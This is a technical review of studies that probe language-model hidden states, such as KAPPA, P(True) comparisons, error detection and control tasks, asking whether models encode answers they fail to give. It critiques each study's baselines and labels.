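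Reasoning text can improve accuracy even when it contains no useful information. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on EntityQuestions was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. Recalling related facts while reasoning also helps, although recalling false ones makes a false answer more likely.

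*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the idea that reasoning retrieves stored facts, and it does not use a probe. According to Google Research's account, the study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context that resembles its pretraining text. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of encoded facts, but only 5% to 15% of those that were not encoded.

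Gekhman and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model expose its hidden knowledge. But an answer the model reaches by reasoning is part of its output. A P(True) score computed after reasoning uses only token probabilities, so it would be one of the external scores that the probe must beat under the definition in *Inside-Out*. Qwen3-32B appears in both studies, so researchers could let it reason about the questions where the probe ranked a never-sampled answer first, and count how many of those answers it then writes or accepts.

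## Multiple-choice benchmarks: where probes gain and where they do not

Gekhman and colleagues found a gap on questions about obscure facts, such as which label a musician records for. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for one on eleven multiple-choice test sets. A probe did hardly better than the model on science and medical questions, but up to 29 points better on questions about misconceptions and social stereotypes.

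Park and colleagues conclude that many wrong answers come from models failing to use what they know. The uneven pattern is also consistent with the probe learning from its labels which answers a particular benchmark treats as right.

### Two probes on one hidden state

The prompt contains a question with three or four options and ends with an unfinished answer such as "The correct answer is (". Park and colleagues record the hidden state at the prompt's last token and train two linear classifiers on it. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. If option 2 is correct and the model picks option 3, the hidden state is labeled 2 for the knowledge probe and 3 for the prediction probe.

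Agreement is the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model pick the same option. Park and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign of unused knowledge. But agreement also falls when the model is right and the probe is wrong, so we have to consider accuracy too.

To make the comparison fair, they tried 32 prompt formats for each model and dataset and kept the one that spread the model's answers most evenly over the options. They also presented each question's options in several orders, so that every position was correct equally often. A general bias toward one position, like Qwen3-0.6B's bias toward YES, is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. They chose the layer using validation data rather than the test set.

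The probes still had 2,208 to 15,000 labeled training items, while the model had no worked examples. The item counts imply that each four-option question appears with its options in eight different orders, so the 2,208 training items for TruthfulQA come from only 276 different questions.

### Where the gains are

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K has school maths problems, BBH has difficult reasoning tasks, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, PubMedQA has questions about medical research, and BBQ has questions that test for social bias. The gain is the probe's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points.

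| Test set | Qwen accuracy | Probe's gain | Agreement | Llama accuracy | Probe's gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0% | +4.4 | 69.6% | 45.1% | +5.5 | 62.1% |
| BBH, language | 61.1% | +5.1 | 69.8% | 59.6% | +3.9 | 73.9% |
| MMLU humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 78.5% | 58.6% | +3.4 | 77.9% |
| MMLU social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 95.9% | 74.0% | −0.6 | 90.5% |
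| MMLU STEM | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 98.5% | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |
| PubMedQA | 72.3% | −0.3 | 89.8% | 75.7% | 0.0 | 96.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
| BBQ-Religion | 79.6% | +0.7 | 98.5% | 67.6% | +10.6 | 79.1% |

The MMLU STEM result is especially informative because the models made many mistakes that a probe could have corrected. Llama got 45.3% of these questions wrong. Its knowledge probe, trained on about 10,000 items with the correct answers, gave a different answer from the model on only 8.9% of them, so it must have repeated at least four fifths of the model's mistakes. If Llama had encoded the right answers in a form a linear probe could read, the probe should have done much better.

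On GSM8K, by contrast, Qwen and its probe pick different options on about 40% of the items, but the probe's accuracy is only 2.5 points higher. The probe alone is right on at most 21% of the items, and in that case the model alone is right on nearly 19%. As in the work by Liu and colleagues, both methods are imperfect and make different mistakes.

Park and colleagues suggest that models trained to write out intermediate steps may not fully use their internal representations when they have to answer at once. But on GSM8K, the probe recovers little of the accuracy lost by answering at once. Qwen was right 91.6% of the time when it could write a free-form answer, presumably with its working, compared with 47.8% when it had to choose an option immediately and 50.3% for the probe. The model can solve most of these problems, but it apparently needs to write out the steps first.

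### Overridden knowledge or a learned convention

For TruthfulQA and BBQ, Park and colleagues propose that models override what they have encoded because they tend to give a definite answer even when they should decline. A BBQ question, for example, might describe an older and a younger person trying to book a taxi and ask which of them struggled with the phone. In about half of BBQ's questions, the story doesn't contain the answer, and the correct option is "undetermined".

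Llama chose "undetermined" in only 13% to 27% of cases on the two BBQ sets, while its knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. The 13% figure presumably comes from BBQ-Age, where Llama's accuracy was lower. If so, at least 37 of the 40 points that Llama lost there were on questions where it should have chosen "undetermined". That would mean it made very few mistakes on stories that contained the answer, and that almost all of the probe's 29-point gain came from choosing "undetermined" more often.

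The probe chose "undetermined" mostly when that answer was correct. It picked "undetermined" for 51% of the BBQ-Age questions and had an accuracy of 89.1%, which is possible only if it chose that answer on at least 90% of the questions where it was correct and on at most 12% of the others. Llama's hidden states clearly distinguish stories that answer the question from stories that don't.

It is less clear that the model knows "undetermined" is the correct answer. Llama may have interpreted the question as asking which person was more likely and made a stereotyped guess, which is the behaviour BBQ was built to detect. The probe was trained on labels that mark "undetermined" as correct when the story does not give the answer, while Llama had to infer this convention from a short instruction and a list of options. On this reading, the probe combines information from the model with a rule learned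 from the answer key.

TruthfulQA also has conventions that a probe can learn, since its true answers are often denials and its false answers are often confident claims. MMLU STEM covers subjects from anatomy to abstract algebra, and it's hard to think of a rule that would pick out the right answer in all of them. The convention reading therefore predicts large gains on TruthfulQA and BBQ and almost none on MMLU STEM. The override reading can explain the same pattern if models override their knowledge mainly on questions that involve a misconception or stereotype.

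Qwen's result on BBQ-Religion doesn't fit a simple version of the convention reading, in which labels guarantee a gain. The probe gained only 0.7 points, although the model got a fifth of the questions wrong and the probe had labels for the same convention. Qwen may already have chosen "undetermined" so often that the rule had little left to correct, but confirming this would require knowing how often it did.

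The gap on TruthfulQA also shrinks in larger models, from 22.2 points for Qwen3-4B to 14.2 for Qwen3-14B and 9.6 for Qwen3-32B. Park and colleagues speculate that smaller models acquire knowledge from larger ones during training but can't use it reliably. Larger models may also be better at identifying what kind of answer a question calls for.

### What could separate the two readings

The two readings make different predictions about some tests, and Park and colleagues ran part of them.

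| Test | If the model overrides its knowledge | If the probe learned a convention | What Park and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the probe to another dataset | It should help wherever the model has the relevant knowledge | It should help only where a similar rule earns marks | Tested, but measured by agreement |
| Put worked examples in the prompt | The gap should persist unless the examples also weaken the habit | Examples that show the rule should close much of the gap | Not tested |
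| Shuffle the options | The gap should persist | A rule about position should stop working, but a rule about content should survive | Done in all experiments |

Shuffling the options rules out a probe that has learned that "C" is usually correct, but not one that has learned to prefer "undetermined", as long as the hidden state encodes which position that option occupies. The gains on BBQ with shuffled options could therefore come from what the model knows or from the probe's learned preference.

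To test transfer, Park and colleagues trained probes on one dataset, used them to modify Llama's activations on another, and measured how much agreement rose. Most transfers had little effect, but probes from TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.72 points. That is impressive because the two sets differ in option labels and number of options. But both sets often reward caution over a confident guess, so both readings predict some transfer between them. A better test would use a probe from a dataset where declining to answer is never marked correct, and would score the result by accuracy.

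The reasoning tasks offer better support for the override reading. When Park and colleagues applied probes trained on GSM8K or BBH's algorithmic tasks to BBH's language tasks, the probes mostly corrected answers to logical questions, such as those about dates or the colours of objects. They lowered accuracy on film recommendations. Probes that had only learned a pattern in the answer key would not obviously help mainly on logical tasks. However, the overall gains on reasoning are only a few points, so this is weak evidence about the much larger gaps on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

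Park and colleagues used only zero-shot prompts and leave other kinds of prompting to future work. Few-shot prompting would be easy to try, but a gain would be hard to interpret, because the examples might teach the model a rule, weaken a habit of hasty answering, or both. Another useful test would be to state the rule in the prompt, for instance by telling the model to choose "undetermined" unless the story gives the answer. If the generated answers then became as accurate as the probe, that would indicate that the model had the information and only needed to be told the rule.

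A researcher could also test recentring, which means adding one constant, fitted to the probe's training labels, to the logit of whichever option says "undetermined". If Llama already gives that option a higher logit when the story doesn't settle the answer, recentring would recover much of the 29-point gain without using the hidden states. Park and colleagues compared the model's option probabilities with the probe's, but they don't report how well the logit for "undetermined" separates stories that settle the answer from stories that don't.

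The answer format also seems to affect Qwen's accuracy. On BBQ-Age, Qwen got 83.2% of questions right in multiple choice and 89.7% when it wrote its own answers. The free-form score is within three points of the 92.5% reached by its probe, which was trained on labeled examples. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because another model graded the free-form answers. On TruthfulQA, however, Qwen's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.7% without the options.

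### KAPPA: writing the probe's verdict into the model

Park and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing the model's activations, with a method they call KAPPA. Let $s$ be the knowledge probe's scores for the options and $r$ the prediction probe's scores. If $r$ is (1, 2, 0, 0), the model is about to choose option 2. If $s$ is (3, 1, 0, 0), the knowledge probe favours option 1. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state that turns the prediction probe's scores into a multiple of the knowledge probe's:

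$$h' = h + W(W^\top W)^{-1}(\alpha s - r),$$

where $W$ contains the prediction probe's weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the prediction scores in the example become (3, 1, 0, 0), and the model should now choose option 1 if later layers use these directions as the prediction probe does. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 30 for a change at one layer and 10 for changes at several layers, so KAPPA greatly amplifies the knowledge probe's preferences.

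| Accuracy | Unmodified | KAPPA, one layer | KAPPA, six layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 67.8% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 73.8% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 34.9% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 60.6% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 84.1% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 63.5% | 53.0% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

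KAPPA closes most of the gap between Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA and the probe's, but only a quarter of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. It did better than a simpler method that adds the same vector to the activations for every question and raised Llama's score to 62.3%. The directions KAPPA changes differ from the output weights for the option labels, so it doesn't simply raise the logit of one label.

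These results show that the information in the knowledge probe can control the answer, but not where that information came from. KAPPA copies the probe's output into the directions that predict the model's choice, whether the probe found the model's own judgement or learned a rule from the answer key. For example, a probe that had learned to choose "undetermined" for stories that don't give the answer would raise accuracy on BBQ through KAPPA.

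The last row of the table shows that KAPPA also transfers the probe's errors to the model. Qwen3-14B was more accurate than its knowledge probe on GSM8K. Changing one layer raised the model's agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. Park and colleagues count higher agreement as better use of the model's knowledge, but here following the probe made the model less accurate. A further test would be to train the "knowledge" probe on something unrelated to correctness, such as which option is shortest. If KAPPA then made the model choose the shortest option, KAPPA's success with correct answers would be weak evidence that the model had already identified them internally but chosen others.

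KAPPA also improved accuracy in every setting tested when the probe was trained on only a tenth of its training data. The probe is therefore unlikely to have learned individual facts from the labels, but it could still have learned a convention, since that takes only a few examples.

KAPPA had a small effect on free-form answers. Park and colleagues trained the probes on multiple-choice questions and applied KAPPA at every token while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and from 89.7% to 89.9% on BBQ-Age, and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. If the free-form test used the same 276 TruthfulQA test questions, the gain on TruthfulQA is about seven more correct answers.

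### P(True) keeps up with the probe on ordinary questions

In the February 2026 study that varied the number of labels on GPT-2, Cho and colleagues also found a similar pattern with a different output measure, P(True), which is the model's own verdict on a proposed answer. They compared P(True) with the same simple classifier on Qwen2-7B, using the same prompt template for every dataset. The datasets included CommonsenseQA, which consists of everyday reasoning questions, and FEVER, which consists of claims to check.

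| AUC, Qwen2-7B | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.931 | 0.477 |
| Probe | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.963 | 0.929 |

P(True) uses no labelled examples, yet it matches the probe fairly closely on three datasets. These ties are less informative than the one on MMLU STEM because P(True)'s AUC was already close to 1, so the probe couldn't have led by much. On TruthfulQA, P(True) ranks answers no better than chance, which a misplaced threshold can't explain. The exact size of the gap between P(True) and the probe is uncertain, because another table in the study reports an AUC of 0.64 for P(True) with the same model and benchmark.

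Cho and colleagues attribute the exception to the design of TruthfulQA. Its questions tend to elicit confident wrong answers, so a measure taken from the output reflects what the model believes rather than what is correct. They therefore don't claim that internal signals are better in general. This explanation fits the P(True) results, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model knows the right answer. If the model believes the misconception, a probe that identifies the true answer is detecting something other than the model's belief. It could be detecting a separate, unused record of the fact, or a difference between true and false answers that it learned from its training labels.

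The study removes one doubt about the 2023 result by showing that high probe scores on TruthfulQA don't depend on leakage between paraphrases. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split, and probes on eleven models still reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Answer length also explains little, since a classifier that used only length had an AUC of 0.54.

Their control for wording is less convincing. They added openings such as "Simply put" or "To be precise" to each answer, and the probe's AUC on unseen questions was still 0.926. This shows that the probe ignores the opening words. But the rest of each answer stayed the same, including whether it was a denial, so the test can't rule out that the probe relies on the cues that Namjoo and colleagues reversed.

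Transfer results suggest that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA learns mostly things specific to that benchmark. Cho and colleagues tested such probes from eight models on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, and the average AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models. These models therefore seem to contain a correctness signal that holds across datasets. For Qwen2-7B, the average rose from 0.66 to 0.905, but P(True) averages 0.936 on the same three datasets, so the probe has no advantage over asking this model directly.

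The published averages leave out the reverse test, in which a probe trained on the three ordinary datasets judges TruthfulQA answers. If that probe did far better than P(True), the convention reading would be hard to defend, because the probe would have had no training on how TruthfulQA answers are worded.

All of these AUCs come from answers that the researchers supplied. When Cho and colleagues tested a probe on CommonsenseQA answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen itself, the AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. The model's own mistakes are much harder for a probe to detect because they are answers the model already favoured, while the supplied wrong answers include many it would never choose.

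## Predicting a model's errors: what text-only baselines show

Many studies attempt the harder task usually called error detection, in which a probe on a model's activations predicts whether an answer the model wrote is wrong. The best-known example is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). Later papers often cite it as evidence that models encode correct answers they don't give.

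### Probes on the answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. These included TriviaQA, maths problems, film reviews and Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by profession. The models wrote free-form answers, which the researchers marked in most datasets with a simple text-matching rule.

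Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response. Orgad and colleagues instead read the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, this raised the probe's AUC from 0.71 to 0.85.

The table compares this probe with the best output readout for each model and dataset. The readouts were P(True) and summaries of the answer tokens' logits or probabilities, such as the lowest token probability.

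| AUC, probe / best readout | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.89 |

For the base models on TriviaQA, the probability of the least likely answer token predicts errors as well as the probe does, and it requires no training. The probe is clearly better on Winobias and maths, but it was trained on up to 10,000 labelled answers per dataset.

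The probes transferred poorly between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, using the layer and token that worked best for the test dataset. They even counted it as a success when the probe ranked the answers in reverse. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but few were higher than the AUC from the lowest logit among the answer tokens. Those that were higher mostly came from pairs of similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding truth rather than a universal one. Each probe may instead have learned what errors look like in one dataset.

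### A perfect detector that knows no answers

An error detector can be perfect without having access to any of the correct answers. In this invented example, a model names the capitals of six countries, and a probe measures how familiar each country's name is to the model.

| Country | Model's answer | Correct? | Probe's score | Capital among ten more guesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Cairo | yes | 0.97 | |
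| Japan | Tokyo | yes | 0.96 | |
| Peru | Lima | yes | 0.93 | |
| Comoros | Mutsamudu | no | 0.31 | no |
| Palau | Koror | no | 0.22 | no |
| Tuvalu | Nanumea | no | 0.18 | no |

The probe has an AUC of 1 and makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but neither the probe nor the model can produce the names Moroni, Ngerulmud or Funafuti. The probe has detected that the model is likely to be wrong about small countries. This helps users decide when to distrust the model, but it isn't unexpressed knowledge of the capitals.

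Some of the signal that probes use to predict errors seems to be present before the model answers. A probe on the last token of the question, before the instruction-tuned Mistral had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.76 on TriviaQA, almost three quarters of the improvement over guessing that the probe achieved at the answer tokens. The simpler explanation is that the probe estimates how hard the question is for the model. It could also, in principle, anticipate a particular mistake, because the model's greedy answer follows from its state at that point.

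Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per question and trained probes to predict how the answers would vary. The probes identified questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Uncertainty would be a good clue to the first group but a poor one to the second, where the model is consistently wrong and hidden knowledge would matter most.

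When a question has only two possible answers, detecting a wrong answer also identifies the right one. The instruction-tuned Mistral was right on 77% of Winobias questions, and its probe had an AUC of 0.92. Under the normal model from earlier sections, switching to the other person whenever the probe predicts an error would raise accuracy to about 88%. The probe may have learned part of this skill from its training labels, but it would still have found the correct answers.

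### Choosing among 30 answers

A better test of knowledge is whether the probe can pick the correct answer from several answers to the same question. The familiarity probe in the example would fail because it would give all answers about Palau the same score. Orgad and colleagues ran this test with their 30 samples, and Gekhman and colleagues later ran a larger version with 1,000. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA.

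| What the 30 samples contain | Greedy answer | Random sample | Most frequent sample | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly correct answers | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Correct and incorrect answers about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| One wrong answer at least half the time, a correct one at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| The same, but never a correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

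Orgad and colleagues emphasise the large gains on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. But they grouped the questions by how often the sampled answers were correct, which guarantees that the most frequent answer scores 0% in the fourth row. In the second row, where the most frequent answer is nearly always correct, choosing answers with the probe lowers accuracy by ten points. Over all questions, the probe beats the most frequent answer by four points. Its lead is two points for the instruction-tuned Llama and zero for the base Llama, and it does three points worse for the base Mistral. On maths, the gains were between 8 and 13 points for three of the four models and zero for the fourth.

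The 15% for a random sample may be the wrong baseline for the 53% in the fourth row. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. Picking one of these samples at random gives the correct answer one time in 30, but picking one of the two towns at random gives it half the time. If the probe gives similar scores to samples with the same answer, the fairer baseline is a random choice among the distinct answers, which Orgad and colleagues don't report.

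### What random labels can rule out

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random but fixed tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. No linguistic rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

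| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network can memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points), perhaps because individual words are harder to identify from that layer.

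Two later papers question the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that pure memorisation is the ideal method for the control task but not for real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that got 74.48% of the random tags right. That result would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that accuracy on random tags may not come from the probe alone, because the activations may make some words easier to memorise.

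For probes of truth, the greater problem is that random labels detect memorisation but not reliance on wording. Namjoo and colleagues' six-feature classifier, which uses no activations, was 68.9% accurate on TruthfulQA. With a random label for each answer, it would score about 50% on new questions. Its selectivity would therefore be about 19 points, which would look reasonable for a probe.

Researchers can design a control to test for a particular cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To account for this, one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUCs exceeded the control's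 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but other cues would need separate controls.

### Ten features of a written conclusion

A text-only baseline measures how well a classifier can predict errors from the visible text, so it tests many cues at once. Villuri and colleagues used one in an experiment that preceded their yes/no verification task. They had models write conclusions from sets of premises, then trained probes on the models' activations to predict which conclusions were correct. They also trained a classifier on ten features of the written answer's length, format and completeness.

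| AUC on new logical structures | Ten text features | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Labels from two AI judges, strict, 4B model | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Labels from two AI judges, lenient, 4B model | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The ten features predicted errors better than the hidden states did, and adding the hidden states to the features didn't improve the predictions. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone can recognise without access to the activations.

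Villuri and colleagues found the same problem when they probed activations before the model had written anything. A classifier using four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe. This supports the concern about the end-of-question probe on TriviaQA, although Orgad and colleagues' questions are much more varied and word count would probably predict their difficulty less well.

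The hidden states almost certainly encode features such as the answer's length, so the probe's lower score doesn't mean that they contain less information than the ten features. A simple rule can be harder for a probe with thousands of weights to learn than for a classifier that receives the right features directly. Villuri and colleagues therefore leave open whether the activations contain information about correctness beyond what is in the text. They claim only that a high probe score can't show that the activations contain such information when the text predicts errors just as well.

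Villuri and colleagues write that text features and automatic labels reproduce the published pattern, but they tested written logical conclusions, not TriviaQA. Their result therefore doesn't show that text features explain the earlier trivia findings. Length and format would probably not distinguish "Caerleon" from "Blaenavon", which are equally complete and well formed. A text-only classifier built from a pretrained language model might distinguish them, but its success would then depend on facts stored in that model. Orgad and colleagues compared their probes only with readouts from the same model, so someone would have to run both kinds of text-only baseline on the answers from that study to see how far the probe's AUC exceeds the baselines' AUC.

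### When a rule supplies the labels

The keyword labels in the first row of the table can also be wrong. Suppose the correct conclusion is "the shop closes early and the staff go home", and a rule accepts any answer that contains most of these words. The rule accepts the fragment "the shop closes early and the staff" and rejects a fair paraphrase, "everyone leaves and the doors are locked before the usual time". Longer answers that copy the premises are also more likely to contain the words by accident.

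A probe trained on such labels can get a high AUC by detecting copied words or length. Testing it on new topics or logical structures doesn't reveal this, because the same rule produces the labels there too. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the rule with two AI judges, which agreed on 99% to 100% of cases, the share of answers counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. At least 65% of the answers the rule had accepted were therefore wrong by the judges' strict standard. The AUCs in the table are also less certain because so few answers were correct.

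Orgad and colleagues also mostly used text matching, accepting an answer if it contained the reference answer before any incorrect alternative. In a manual check, the rule was accurate in almost all cases. Text matching is much more reliable when the answer is a short name than when it is a whole conclusion.

Orgad and colleagues' way of locating the answer tokens is more worrying. For open-ended questions, they searched the response for the reference answer, and asked a language model to extract the answer only if the search failed. So the search located most correct answers, while the language model extracted most incorrect ones. If the language model tended to include an extra word, the probe would read a different kind of token in incorrect answers and could use that difference to identify them. Orgad and colleagues chose this method for efficiency and note that the language model could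 have extracted every answer. It isn't clear that this affected the results, but extracting all answers the same way would remove the doubt.

### Queries with misleading wording

Probes clearly beat text-only baselines on a different kind of label in *Structured but Silent* (2026). Choo, Song and colleagues predicted three yes/no properties of a user's request: whether it needs information from an outside source, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks to change something, as a booking does. They trained probes on the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and text-only classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. The text-only classifiers used either counts of words and short strings or sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed by another network to represent a sentence's meaning.

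One test used 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right. Guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
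|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, four worked examples | 68.0% | not reported |
| Best text-only classifier | 86.0% | 38.6% |
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The results for the other three models were similar. On the misleading requests, the probes scored between 58.2% and 62.3%, about 20 points or more above every text-only classifier. The language models had evidently computed something about what a request requires that simple word statistics and this sentence encoder did not capture. The probe still lost more than 30 points when the wording became misleading, so it also relied on surface cues.

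Two differences from the written conclusions favour the probe on this task. First, Choo and colleagues wrote the requests to make superficial cues misleading, so word counts can't always be used to identify the correct label, whereas incorrect conclusions were often visibly incomplete. Second, the label describes the request, not whether the model's answer is right. Everything needed to assign the label is in the text, so the probe's success is evidence that the model understood what it read, not that it knows facts it doesn't state. As in the geometry audit, the network made visible information easier to use.

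Choo and colleagues interpret the difference between the probe's 94.0% and the generated answers' 68.0% as information that the models encode but don't reliably express. The text-only classifier undermines this interpretation because it reached 86.0% on the same requests. A classifier trained on the labels can therefore gain 18 of the 26 points without seeing the model's activations. Both classifiers learned from the labels how Choo and colleagues apply their categories, while the model had a written description and four examples.

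The gap also varies with how clearly the prompt specifies the category. For requests that change something, the prompt gave an explicit rule to go by the literal verb, and the probe beat Llama's answers by only 1.2 points. It beat them by 18.5 points on whether a request needs outside information, which depends on a less obvious boundary between what a model should already know and what it should look up. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt or some training might let the models express the labels. Fine-tuning the models on the same 1,600 requests would test this.

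### Planted errors in arithmetic

Detecting an error in the text a model reads is also different from predicting whether the model will make one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number or unit. They trained a probe to tell the corrupted contexts from the originals, then tested whether its score predicted which corrupted contexts would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one.

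The probe detected the planted errors with AUCs of 0.985 to 0.997 across four models, one of which was tested with and without written reasoning. The same probe predicted wrong final answers no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the models know about the error but don't report it. However, they compared the probe with the models' token uncertainty and stated confidence in the answer. Neither of these outputs measures whether an earlier step is wrong, which is what the probe was trained to predict. Applying P(True) to the earlier step would be a much closer comparison.

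Goel and colleagues also didn't train a text-only classifier, but one of their probes is close to one. It uses the average of the tokens' fixed starting vectors at layer 0, before the network has processed anything. This average depends only on which tokens the text contains and how often. The probe already reached an AUC of about 0.91, so most of the near-perfect detection may come from the visible numbers and units. Goel and colleagues attribute the 0.91 to later tokens that carry traces of the processed error, which can't be right because no processing has happened at layer 0.

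Their strongest evidence against a purely superficial signal is that the probe detected types of error absent from its training data, with AUCs above 0.91. For results too high by one, the AUCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. But the problems come from 12 templates with fixed sets of numbers, so even these errors could produce numbers that rarely appear in correct solutions. Running the same test on the layer-0 averages would show how much the network's computation adds.

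The models rarely solved these problems, which helps explain the failure to predict final answers. With a correct context, they were right only 23% to 31% of the time, except for the model with written reasoning, which did worse. The published percentages for Qwen3-4B imply 86 problems per condition. It solved 25 of them without a planted error, so at most 25 planted errors could have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 25 such cases and 61 others, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a test on any one model could have missed a weak ability to predict failure.

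Goel and colleagues also tested only the probe they had trained to detect corruption. All the contexts in the second test were corrupted, so there was little reason to expect the probe's score to vary with whether the final answer was correct. A probe trained directly to predict wrong final answers might find a signal that this one missed. Its accuracy would be evidence about the activations only if it were higher than that of a classifier given the problem and the planted error as text.
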